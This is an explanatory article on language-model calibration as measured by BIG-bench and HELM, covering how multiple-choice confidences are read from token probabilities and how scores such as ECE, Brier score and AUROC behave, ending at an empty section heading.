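# Calibration of language models as measured by BIG-bench and HELM

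## What calibration is, and what BIG-bench and HELM set out to measure

A language model writes text step by step, computing at each step a probability for every piece of text it could add next. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model gives 70% probability to each of many answers, and about 70% of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. BIG-bench and HELM, two broad benchmarks from 2022, measured calibration across many models and kinds of question. On BIG-bench, larger models were better calibrated. On HELM, more accurate models were better calibrated in some tests and worse in others.

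### From token probabilities to confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text called tokens. A short, common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually several. After the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.1 over the thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer made of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.4. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced HELM, requires no access to a model's internals. It treats the model as a black box that returns text and the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, because that was the access outside researchers had.

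Strictly, the 0.3 on "Sydney" estimates how often a passage that begins this way continues with "Sydney", a mistake people do make in writing. It is not the chance that Sydney is the capital. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, take it as known that language models are well calibrated about the next token on text like their training text. The harder test is whether the probabilities are also well calibrated when read as chances of being right. In that use, the probability a model gives to an answer is called its confidence. By default, this means its confidence in the answer it ranks first.

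Likewise, a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, ran this check on 14 months of American forecasts for 42 locations. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low ones were not. The Weather Channel gave a same-day 20% chance of rain nearly five thousand times, and it rained in only 5.5% of those cases. This error shows only across many forecasts, because a single forecast of 20% is compatible with both a dry day and a wet day.

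Liang and colleagues give a similar example in HELM. Suppose a model labels 1,000 sentences as toxic, meaning abusive or hateful, and gives each label a probability of 0.7. If the model is well calibrated, around 700 of the sentences should be toxic. If only 400 are, the model is overconfident, and if 900 are, it is underconfident. The example is close to a real use, since one of HELM's test sets consists of reader comments from news sites, and a moderation system that acts above some probability threshold depends on the probabilities being well calibrated.

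### Accuracy and discrimination are different things

Calibration differs from accuracy, the share of answers that are right, and from discrimination, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable.

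Two models can be equally accurate and still differ in calibration and discrimination. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 questions and get 90 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help find the ten mistakes. Model B gives each right answer 0.99 and each wrong answer 0.97. Its discrimination is perfect, because sorting its answers by confidence puts all ten mistakes at the bottom. But it is less well calibrated than A, since every answer given 0.97 is wrong, and a user who saw one of those answers alone would have every reason to believe it.

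The better model depends on the use. B works very well for someone with a batch of already marked answers, who can find the cutoff between 0.97 and 0.99 and discard later answers that fall below it. Someone deciding whether to act on a single answer, given the harm a mistake would do, needs a confidence that matches the chance that the answer is right, which B cannot supply. Ideally, a model would give high confidence to its correct answers and low confidence to the rest, and its stated confidence would match how often it is correct.

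Meteorologists have long distinguished calibration, which they call reliability, from discrimination. Bickel and Kim note that a forecaster who announces the long-run average every day is well calibrated. In their data it rained about 21% of the time, so a daily forecast of 21% would have been well calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists reliability and discrimination separately among nine aspects of forecast quality.

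Liang and colleagues also kept the two apart in HELM. Besides calibration, they measured selective classification, in which a model answers only the questions it is most confident about and abstains on the rest. One of their scores is the accuracy on the most confident tenth of the answers. They wanted both measurements because many models rank questions by difficulty quite well even when their probabilities are wrong. Conversely, as model A shows, a good calibration result alone is no evidence that a model is less confident when it is wrong.

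### Base models and what comes after

A model's calibration depends partly on how it was trained. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text. Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards responses that people prefer.

Researchers do not use these terms uniformly. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, their plain-language account of HELM, Bommasani, Liang and Lee use "instruction tuning" for any fine-tuning with human feedback, including RLHF. By the HELM team's count, only a few of its 30 models had such training: OpenAI's text-davinci-002, some much smaller OpenAI models, and one model from Anthropic. HELM's first results therefore describe mostly base models, as do those of Kadavath and colleagues, apart from one brief experiment with RLHF. Today's chatbots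 have had both kinds of further training, which, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, harms calibration even where it raises accuracy.

### The two benchmarks

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, is named after the imitation game, Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks. The subjects include linguistics, mathematics, common sense and science, and the contributors aimed for problems they believed were beyond the models of the time. Human experts also did the tasks to provide a baseline.

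*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), written by a BIG-bench contributor, lists the models tested as OpenAI's GPT models and both dense and sparse transformers. Transformers are the standard network design for language models, and sparse ones use only part of the network for each token. The models ranged from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This range makes the benchmark especially useful for studying calibration, because researchers can compare very small and very large models on the same tasks and see whether calibration improves or worsens with size.

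Most later users of BIG-bench have cared about accuracy. Researchers cut the collection down to BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they kept only tasks scored by multiple choice or by exact match with the right answer. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) describes BIG-bench and this subset as the de facto benchmarks of general reasoning for several years. BIG-bench's calibration analysis is less well known, and Kadavath and colleagues did much to keep attention on it by testing Anthropic's models on all of the multiple-choice tasks.

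Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models created HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, to fill gaps in the evidence on how models perform. Developers had each chosen their own test datasets, and the papers introducing two prominent models, Google's T5 and Anthropic's model, had no datasets in common. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on 17.9% of the benchmark's core scenarios (HELM's term for use cases with their test data). Liang and colleagues raised that to 96% by running 30 models from 12 organisations themselves, with the same prompts for every model and usually five worked examples in each prompt.

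HELM has 16 core scenarios. Nine are question-answering datasets, including trivia from web searches, school science and a 57-subject exam called MMLU. Two involve ranking search results, and two involve summarizing news. The remaining three cover the sentiment of film reviews, toxic comments, and a mixed set of classification tasks such as sorting bank customers' queries. HELM uses seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It measures calibration in 14 of the 16 scenarios, leaving out the two summarization datasets because their outputs are hard to mark as simply right or wrong.

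HELM includes calibration partly because measuring it requires only a model's text and probabilities. HELM collected desirable properties from the topic lists of AI conferences, then kept those that an outsider could measure without knowing how a model was built or what happened inside it, which ruled out interpretability. HELM also includes calibration because a designer who can rely on a model's confidence can send doubtful cases to a person.

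Liang and colleagues contrast HELM with collections like BIG-bench, in which each dataset usually comes with one metric, most often accuracy. This describes the task collection fairly but leaves out the BIG-bench collaboration's analysis of calibration. The more important difference is that HELM's 30 models vary in training data, architecture and tuning as well as size, so a calibration gap between two of them has many possible causes. HELM is much better suited to showing whether the relation between accuracy and calibration holds across use cases, because it tested every model on the same scenarios under the same conditions.

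Few developers report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration figures.

### What earlier research led people to expect

In 2022, research on image recognition gave good reason to expect larger models to be worse calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared LeNet, an old five-layer network, with a modern 110-layer ResNet on a standard set of images in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. When the team varied the depth and width of a ResNet separately, calibration error grew substantially with both.

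Guo and colleagues also offered a mechanism. Training penalises a network for giving low probability to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by making the network more confident. This extra confidence carries over to new images, where it is not always justified. In one training run, errors on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved that size was the cause, and they found that less regularisation (constraints that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely) also went with worse calibration. Still, a natural reading of the results was that larger networks are more overconfident.

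*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) suggested that reading was too simple. It assembled measurements on 180 image models from 16 families. Some of the newest and most accurate families, notably Vision Transformers, which borrow their design from language models, were also among the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on images like those they had trained on, but they were better calibrated on images that differed from the training set, such as blurred photographs or drawings. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining could explain the differences between families, and the team's best guess was architecture.

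It was unclear how much of this would carry over to text. The mechanism Guo and colleagues described requires a network that makes almost no errors on its training data. A model predicting the next word of ordinary prose rarely gets that far, because most sentences could continue in several ways. There was little direct evidence on language models, and most of it was discouraging. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and reported "a relatively emphatic no". The models' confidence was often close to 0 or 1. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 put almost all its probability on respiration and almost none on photosynthesis. UnifiedQA, one of the systems they found badly calibrated, had received extra training on question answering, so the result did not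 establish how a base model would behave.

Kadavath and colleagues write that earlier work on language models typically found that the probabilities needed adjusting before they were well calibrated. As an exception, they mention that DeepMind had briefly studied the calibration of Gopher, its large 2021 model, on MMLU, with promising results. This prompted Kadavath and colleagues to try various formats for multiple-choice questions.

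## How a multiple-choice probability is read from a model

A language model gives probabilities only for the next token, so it has no ready-made probability for "option B". To get a confidence for each option, a researcher must write the question as a prompt, decide which tokens stand for which option, and convert their probabilities into numbers that add up to 1. The two main ways of doing this can give very different confidences for the same model and question.

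### The joint format

In the joint format, the prompt lists all the options with letters. HELM's prompt for anatomy questions from MMLU starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Worked examples follow, each with a question, four lettered options and a line such as "Answer: C". The test question and its options come next, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The next token should be a letter, so a single query gives the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

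For example, a model might be given the question "Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?" with the options A. oxygen, B. carbon dioxide, C. nitrogen and D. water vapour. It might assign a probability of 0.04 to A, 0.72 to B, 0.024 to C and 0.016 to D. These add up to 0.80, and the other 0.20 is on tokens that aren't option letters, such as "The". Renormalizing, which means dividing each letter's probability by 0.80, gives 5%, 90%, 3% and 2%. The model's answer is B, with a confidence of 90%.

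Renormalizing hides how much probability lay outside the letters. If the four letters had shared only 0.08 in the same proportions, the confidence would still have been 90%. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) distinguishes this problem from models' better-known tendency to favour certain letters. It also describes an experiment in which GPT-3 gave A the highest probability for both orders of the same list, a sign that it had not connected the letters to the options.

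The probability also depends on which tokens are counted for each option. In many models, "B" with a space before it is a different token from "B" without one. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives a more extreme example from Jais, an Arabic and English model. On Arabic questions, the Latin option letters held only 48% of the model's probability on average. Adding the Arabic spellings of the letters raised this to 93% and changed the top-ranked option on 35% of the questions, but accuracy and calibration error barely moved.

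### The separate format

In the separate format, the researcher puts each option in turn after the question, without showing the model the full list, and multiplies the probabilities of the option's tokens. Four options therefore take four queries. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls this cloze scoring and notes the advantage that the order of the options cannot influence the result.

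Suppose that in the plant question "oxygen" and "nitrogen" are single tokens, with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.03. "Carbon" has a probability of 0.2 and "dioxide" has a probability of 0.8 after it, so the whole option has a probability of 0.16. "Water" has a probability of 0.05 and "vapour" has a probability of 0.2 after it, which makes 0.01. The four options add up to 0.32, so after renormalizing, the confidence in carbon dioxide is 0.16/0.32, or 50%, compared with 90% in the joint format.

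Paraphrases explain part of the difference. Suppose the model also gives "CO2" a probability of 0.40. "CO2" is the same answer as "carbon dioxide", but the calculation leaves out its probability because it isn't on the list. If the list had said "CO2" instead of "carbon dioxide", the same model's confidence in the right answer would have been 71%. Kadavath and colleagues illustrate the problem with "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", two ways of giving one answer, so they did not expect good calibration when the prompt doesn't show the options.

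*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem the name in its title. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" when asked for the most populous nation in North America. When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" in the list of options, GPT-3 ranks "Canada" first, because "U.S. of A." is a rare way to write the country's name.

Option length also distorts the result. Every extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below 1, so longer options tend to get lower probabilities. The usual remedy is length normalization, which replaces the probability of an option with T tokens by its T-th root, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In the example, carbon dioxide goes from 0.16 to 0.4 and water vapour from 0.01 to 0.1, while the one-token options don't change. After renormalizing, the confidence in carbon dioxide rises to 62%, but water vapour also rises,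 from 3% to 15%, only because it has two tokens.

A further method divides each option's probability by the probability of the same text without the question:

score = P(option | question) / P(option alone)

One way to score an option is to divide its probability after the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. The score measures how much more likely the question makes the option, so a phrase isn't at a disadvantage for being rare. Suppose the probabilities after the question are 0.12 for oxygen, 0.16 for carbon dioxide, 0.03 for nitrogen and 0.01 for water vapour, and the probabilities after "Answer:" alone are 0.0012, 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.00025. The scores are then 100, 800, 60 and 40. They aren't probabilities, but dividing them by their sum gives a confidence of 80% in carbon dioxide.

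| Option | Joint | Separate | Separate, length-normalized | Separate, corrected for the option alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 5% | 38% | 18% | 10% |
| Carbon dioxide | 90% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| Nitrogen | 3% | 9% | 5% | 6% |
| Water vapour | 2% | 3% | 15% | 4% |

All four methods pick the right answer here, so they would score the same on accuracy. Calibration depends on the probabilities, which range from 50% to 90%.

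On real datasets the methods often pick different answers as well. Holtzman and colleagues estimated the probability of the option alone after a short stock phrase, such as "the answer is:", because estimates with no context varied wildly. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 61.0% with plain probabilities, 57.4% with length normalization and 66.7% with the correction for the probability of the option alone. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the same methods gave 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%. There is still no single standard. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation*, which covers a current evaluation toolkit, lists normalization by characters, by tokens and by the probability of the option alone.

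### How much the format changed HELM's results

Liang and colleagues tested six models with the joint format, the separate format and the corrected version, which they call "separate-calibrated". "Calibrated" here refers to the correction and doesn't mean that the resulting confidences match accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of OPT, a 175-billion-parameter base model from Meta, and Anthropic-LM, a 52-billion-parameter model with RLHF. OpenBookQA consists of school science questions. Guessing would score 25% on either dataset.

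| Model and scenario | Separate | Separate, corrected | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, HellaSwag | 79.1% | 54.8% | 30.2% |
| OPT, OpenBookQA | 44.6% | 58.6% | 30.9% |
| Anthropic-LM, OpenBookQA | 44.4% | 55.8% | 69.6% |

On HellaSwag, OPT's accuracy falls from nearly 80% in the separate format to little better than guessing in the joint format, even though only the joint prompts have room for worked examples. HellaSwag suits the separate format because each option is a continuation of the text, and base models learn to continue text. The formats ranked in the same order of accuracy for all six models on HellaSwag, and calibration followed the same pattern, with calibration error lowest in the separate format and highest in the joint one.

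On OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU, five of the six models were least accurate in the joint format, while Anthropic-LM was most accurate in it. On OpenBookQA, OPT and Anthropic-LM scored nearly the same in either version of the separate format, but almost 40 points apart in the joint format. Using one format for every model makes a benchmark uniform, but it can favour the models that handle that format well.

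HELM generally uses the joint format unless earlier research favours another method or the options naturally continue the text. Liang and colleagues give three reasons: the format takes one query per question, allows worked examples, and lets the model compare options, so choices like "none of the above" make more sense. HELM uses it by default for MMLU and TruthfulQA. In five other question-answering scenarios, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list.

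The paper is less clear about which format it used for HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. It gives HellaSwag as an example of a dataset suited to the separate format, but its list of defaults does not settle the format for either dataset. Records published by Stanford (2024) show that a later HELM run used the joint format for OpenBookQA. The uncertainty is unfortunate because HELM uses these two datasets to show that accuracy and calibration can be related in opposite ways.

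### Letters and worked examples on BIG-bench

Kadavath and colleagues firmly favoured lettered options. They ran the BIG-bench multiple-choice tasks both with letters and in the benchmark's default format, and calibration was worse in the default format. That format also lists the options, each after the word "choice:", but the model has to write out the full text of its answer.

This comparison tests whether answering with a letter is better than answering with the full text. It doesn't test whether seeing the options matters, because both formats show them. A letter is a single token, so the options no longer differ in length, and there is only one way to write it. Kadavath and colleagues also call it crucial that the model sees the options first, but they support this with the argument about paraphrases. HELM's HellaSwag result shows that the opposite can hold when the options are continuations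 of a passage.

Differences between the models probably also account for some of the disagreement. The base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested are close relatives of Anthropic-LM, the only model in HELM's comparison that did best with letters on three of the four datasets. Only some models of 2022 seem to have had the skill of connecting a letter to an option. A model without it may favour a letter for reasons unrelated to the question, and its confidence is then a poor measure of its knowledge. We therefore can't assume that every base model of that period was as well calibrated with letters as the ones Kadavath and colleagues tested. The skill doesn't depend on RLHF, since their base models already had it.

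Calibration on BIG-bench was typically good with no worked examples in the prompt (0-shot), and it improved with five examples drawn at random from the same task as the question (5-shot). But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made calibration worse.

When HELM varied the number of examples from 0 to 16, one example gave clearly higher accuracy than none in almost every scenario, but adding more brought no consistent gain. This suggests that the first example mostly shows the model what form an answer should take. HELM also used the same examples for every question in a run and repeated each run with three different sets. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst set was under 3 percentage points of accuracy. On one reading-comprehension dataset, however, the largest original GPT-3 scored 0.376 out of 1 with one set and 0.636 with another.

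### Why chat models are harder to read

The joint format assumes that the next token is the answer. A base model that has just seen several lines like "Answer: C" will usually continue with a letter. A chat model may instead begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer. It still assigns probabilities to A, B, C and D, but they may have little to do with the answer it goes on to write.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the letter with the highest first-token probability differs from the option chosen in the written response. It tested six open chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model, 13.2% for the largest, and between 9% and 15% for the Mistral family. The smallest Llama 2 model got 41.0% right in its written answers but only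 34.9% by first token. It also refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, where scoring by first token alone would still have recorded an answer each time.

On opinion survey questions, telling the models to start their answer with a letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but didn't remove it. Showing them a sample answer often made the mismatch worse. After a template ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model ranked C as the most likely first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when it was told to start with a letter.

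Wang and colleagues compared answers and did not measure calibration, but their result is a serious problem for anyone measuring it. If the first-token probabilities put 90% on C and the model then writes A, the 90% is not its confidence in the answer the user reads. Poor calibration in a chat model may therefore come partly from how researchers read its probabilities. *Look at the Text* (2024) recommends using the written answer, which it found more stable when the questions were altered. The written answer shows which option the model chose but doesn't give a probability for it.

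One workaround is to add the start of an answer to the prompt. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, put "My answer is" after the question and read the probabilities at that point, where an answer label is the natural next token. This still requires access to the probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide, so Song and colleagues tested only open models. Even when a provider supplies probabilities, the ordinary chat interface may not be enough. NVIDIA's guide to running such tests, *Log-Probability Evaluation*, requires an interface that simply continues a given text.

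In 2022, HELM could not score five of its 30 models, including T5, on tasks that need probabilities. AI21 Labs' interface returned incorrect probabilities, and Liang and colleagues say they left out the company's calibration results for that reason. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they describe AI21's three models as poorly calibrated, with errors of about 0.5 or more on several datasets. Those errors may only reflect the faulty probabilities.

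When a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can ask it to state its confidence in words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that this is a different measurement from reading the probabilities, and that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other.

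## How calibration is scored

Every common calibration score uses the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was right. The scores combine these differently and can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 20 questions and each gets 12 right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.9 to ten of its answers, seven of which are right, and 0.5 to the other ten, five of which are right. Model B assigns a confidence of 0.6 to all 20 answers.

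### Expected calibration error

The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins, which are groups with similar confidence, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. Model A's answers fall into two bins. In one, the confidence is 0.9 and the accuracy is 0.7, a gap of 0.2. In the other, both are 0.5. Each bin holds half the answers, so A's ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. Model B's answers all fall into one bin, where the confidence and the accuracy (12/20) are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0.

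A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. Perfectly calibrated bins lie on the diagonal. A's more confident bin lies below it, a sign of overconfidence, and an underconfident bin would lie above it.

Liang and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of answers in each. Their appendix gives one ECE formula for unlimited data and another for a real test set, but the second omits the absolute value. As printed, it would let overconfidence in one bin cancel underconfidence in another, and the sum would equal average confidence minus overall accuracy. Suppose model C assigns a confidence of 0.9 to ten answers and 0.5 to another ten, and gets seven right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are +0.2 and −0.2, so C's ECE is 0.20, but the printed formula gives 0.

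The omission is probably a misprint, since the first definition has the absolute value and the bins would serve no purpose without it. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 recent models, reports the signed difference as the "calibration gap" because its sign shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall.

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them:

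RMS calibration error = √(sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × (accuracy − average confidence)²)

Squaring the gaps gives more weight to large ones. For model A, the RMS calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.04), or about 0.14, compared with an ECE of 0.10. Kadavath and colleagues report both and consider the RMS version better motivated in theory, though less common.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins:

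Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer that A gives at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Each answer at 0.5 adds 0.25 either way. A's score is therefore (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.25)/20 = 0.25. B's score is (12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36)/20 = 0.24.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true probabilities. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model gives it a confidence of p. The expected score is

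0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, its expected Brier score is lowest when the model's confidence is 0.7. Raising the confidence to 0.9 adds 0.04 to the score, and so does lowering it to 0.5. ECE, however, can be low even when the confidence in individual answers is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, as model B does.

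The same algebra splits the Brier score into two parts. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, describe them as the squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the split is

Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + average over answers of a × (1 − a)

where a is the accuracy in the answer's bin. For A this gives 0.02 + 0.23, and for B it gives 0 + 0.24. The second part gets smaller as the model separates likely answers from unlikely ones. If A had said 0.7 instead of 0.9, the first part would vanish, and its Brier score would be 0.23, the best of the three.

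### Scores for discrimination

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Model A has 12 right and 8 wrong answers, which make 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 35 pairs, the wrong answer does in 15, and 46 are ties. A's AUROC is therefore (35 + 46/2)/96, or 0.60. All of B's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.50, the level of chance.

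HELM's two measures of selective classification are the accuracy on the most confident 10% of answers and the area under the coverage-accuracy curve, where coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. If a₁ is the accuracy on the single most confident answer, a₂ the accuracy on the top two, and so on up to all n answers, then

area = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)/n

The top 10% of A's answers are two of the ten it gave with 0.9 confidence. If ties are broken at random, their expected accuracy is 0.70. A's accuracy stays at 0.70 until coverage reaches half, then falls to 0.60 at full coverage, so the area under its accuracy-coverage curve is 0.67. B's accuracy is 0.60 at every level of coverage.

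Both measures increase with accuracy as well as discrimination. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence would score 0.95 on both, far above A. The scores show how well a model discriminates only when compared with its overall accuracy, which is 0.60 for A and B.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model A with 0.9 changed to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
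| RMS calibration error (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on the most confident 10% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Area under the coverage-accuracy curve | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't show which of its answers to trust, because it is the same for all of them. Relabelling can't change that. A has the worst ECE and Brier score, but its confidence separates answers that are right 70% of the time from answers that are right half the time. Anyone with enough marked answers to notice that A is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 can correct the number and get the best scores in the table. Methods such as temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one constant, make this general kind of correction.

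Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. But a developer who can recalibrate a model should probably care more about discrimination, which AUROC measures and which is much harder to add afterwards.

### What a Brier score can't be compared with

Because the Brier score covers both qualities and doesn't use bins, ffrench-Constant and colleagues make it their main measure. They ask each model four-option questions and have it state its confidence in the answer it chooses. A model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse.

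A model can score worse than this baseline without being badly calibrated. Model B is perfectly calibrated and right 60% of the time, but its score of 0.24 is also worse than the guesser's 0.1875. This is because the score covers only the chosen answer, and it is harder to predict whether an answer is right when it has a 60% chance of being right than when it has a 25% chance.

A firmer limit is 0.25. Any score above it must include some calibration error, because a × (1 − a) is never higher than 0.25. The worst model in the test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, so it was certainly miscalibrated.

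Scoring all four options removes the oddity. If B spread its remaining 0.4 evenly over the other three options, its Brier score over all four would be about 0.15. The guesser, which puts 0.25 on each option, would still score 0.1875.

### The weaknesses of ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all 20 of model C's answers go into one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE drops from 0.20 to 0. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can make the measured calibration error smaller than the true error but not larger. They also construct an extreme case in which the binned error is 0 and the true RMS error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1.

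They found the same effect in practice with VGG16, an image classifier they had already recalibrated. Measured on 25,000 photographs with 15 bins, its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02. With more bins, it was at least twice as high. These were RMS errors, but ECE behaved the same way.

Calibration scores depend on how researchers draw the bins as well as how many they use. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. If a model gives most of its answers a confidence above 0.9, the last bin holds most of the answers and averages those at 0.91 with those at 0.999. On four-option questions, the top answer always has a confidence of at least 0.25, so two of ten equal-width bins are always empty. Equal-count bins avoid both problems because each holds the same number of answers. They show more detail where most of the answers are, but the lowest bin may stretch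 from 0.3 to 0.7, and overconfidence in one part of that range can cancel out underconfidence in another.

Using more bins only partly solves the problem, because small bins are noisy. Suppose a bin holds ten answers at 0.7 from a perfectly calibrated model. The chance that exactly seven are right is only 27%. Any other result produces a gap, and because ECE ignores the direction of gaps, they add up across bins instead of canceling out. The expected gap in this bin is 0.11, though the true error is 0. With 1,000 answers in the bin, it would be about 0.01. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per bin (*Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, 2021).

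Binning lowers the estimated calibration error and noise raises it, by amounts that depend on the test. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found by simulation that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the sample size. A fixed number of bins, such as ten, therefore can't suit both a task with 100 questions and one with 10,000.

The 2021 paper argues that noise is unlikely to favour one method over another, so comparisons of calibration methods remain reliable. This assumption is less safe when the models differ greatly in confidence. With 100 answers in each bin, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.04 if its confidence is always near 0.5, but under 0.02 if its confidence is always near 0.95, because outcomes vary most near even odds. On a small test set, a more accurate model can look better calibrated for this reason alone, which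 matters for any claim that accuracy and calibration improve together.

Kumar and colleagues correct the RMS version with an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected contribution of noise from each bin's squared gap. It needs far fewer answers for the same precision, because the number grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it. According to the 2021 paper, no unbiased estimator was known for ECE itself.

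Newer proposals avoid the usual bins or measure error on held-out data. *V-ECE* (2026) uses one set of answers to estimate how accuracy depends on confidence and another to measure the error, so a poor fit can only lower the estimated error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes an alternative based on ranking and states that binning is still the most widely used method.

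ECE also usually measures calibration only for the top answer. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that assigns a probability of 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The patient needs the 10% to be well calibrated too, but a top-answer score doesn't measure it.

Scoring every option instead of only the top answer changes the scale of the result. Suppose a model always gives one of four options a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the others, and its top answer is right 70% of the time. Its top-answer ECE is 0.20. The other options get about 0.033 each. If the right answers in the other 30% of cases are spread evenly among them, each is right 10% of the time, a gap of 0.067. The ECE over all options is ¼ × 0.20 + ¾ × 0.067, or 0.10, which is half the top-answer ECE. With ten options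 and the same probability and accuracy for the top answer, it would be 0.04.

Overconfidence on one task can also cancel underconfidence on another, however many bins are used. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer, and gets 50% of physics questions and 90% of history questions right. On a test with equal numbers of both, its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is 0. ECE groups answers only by confidence, so a low value on a broad collection of tasks doesn't show that the model is well calibrated on each task.

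### Choices that make studies hard to compare

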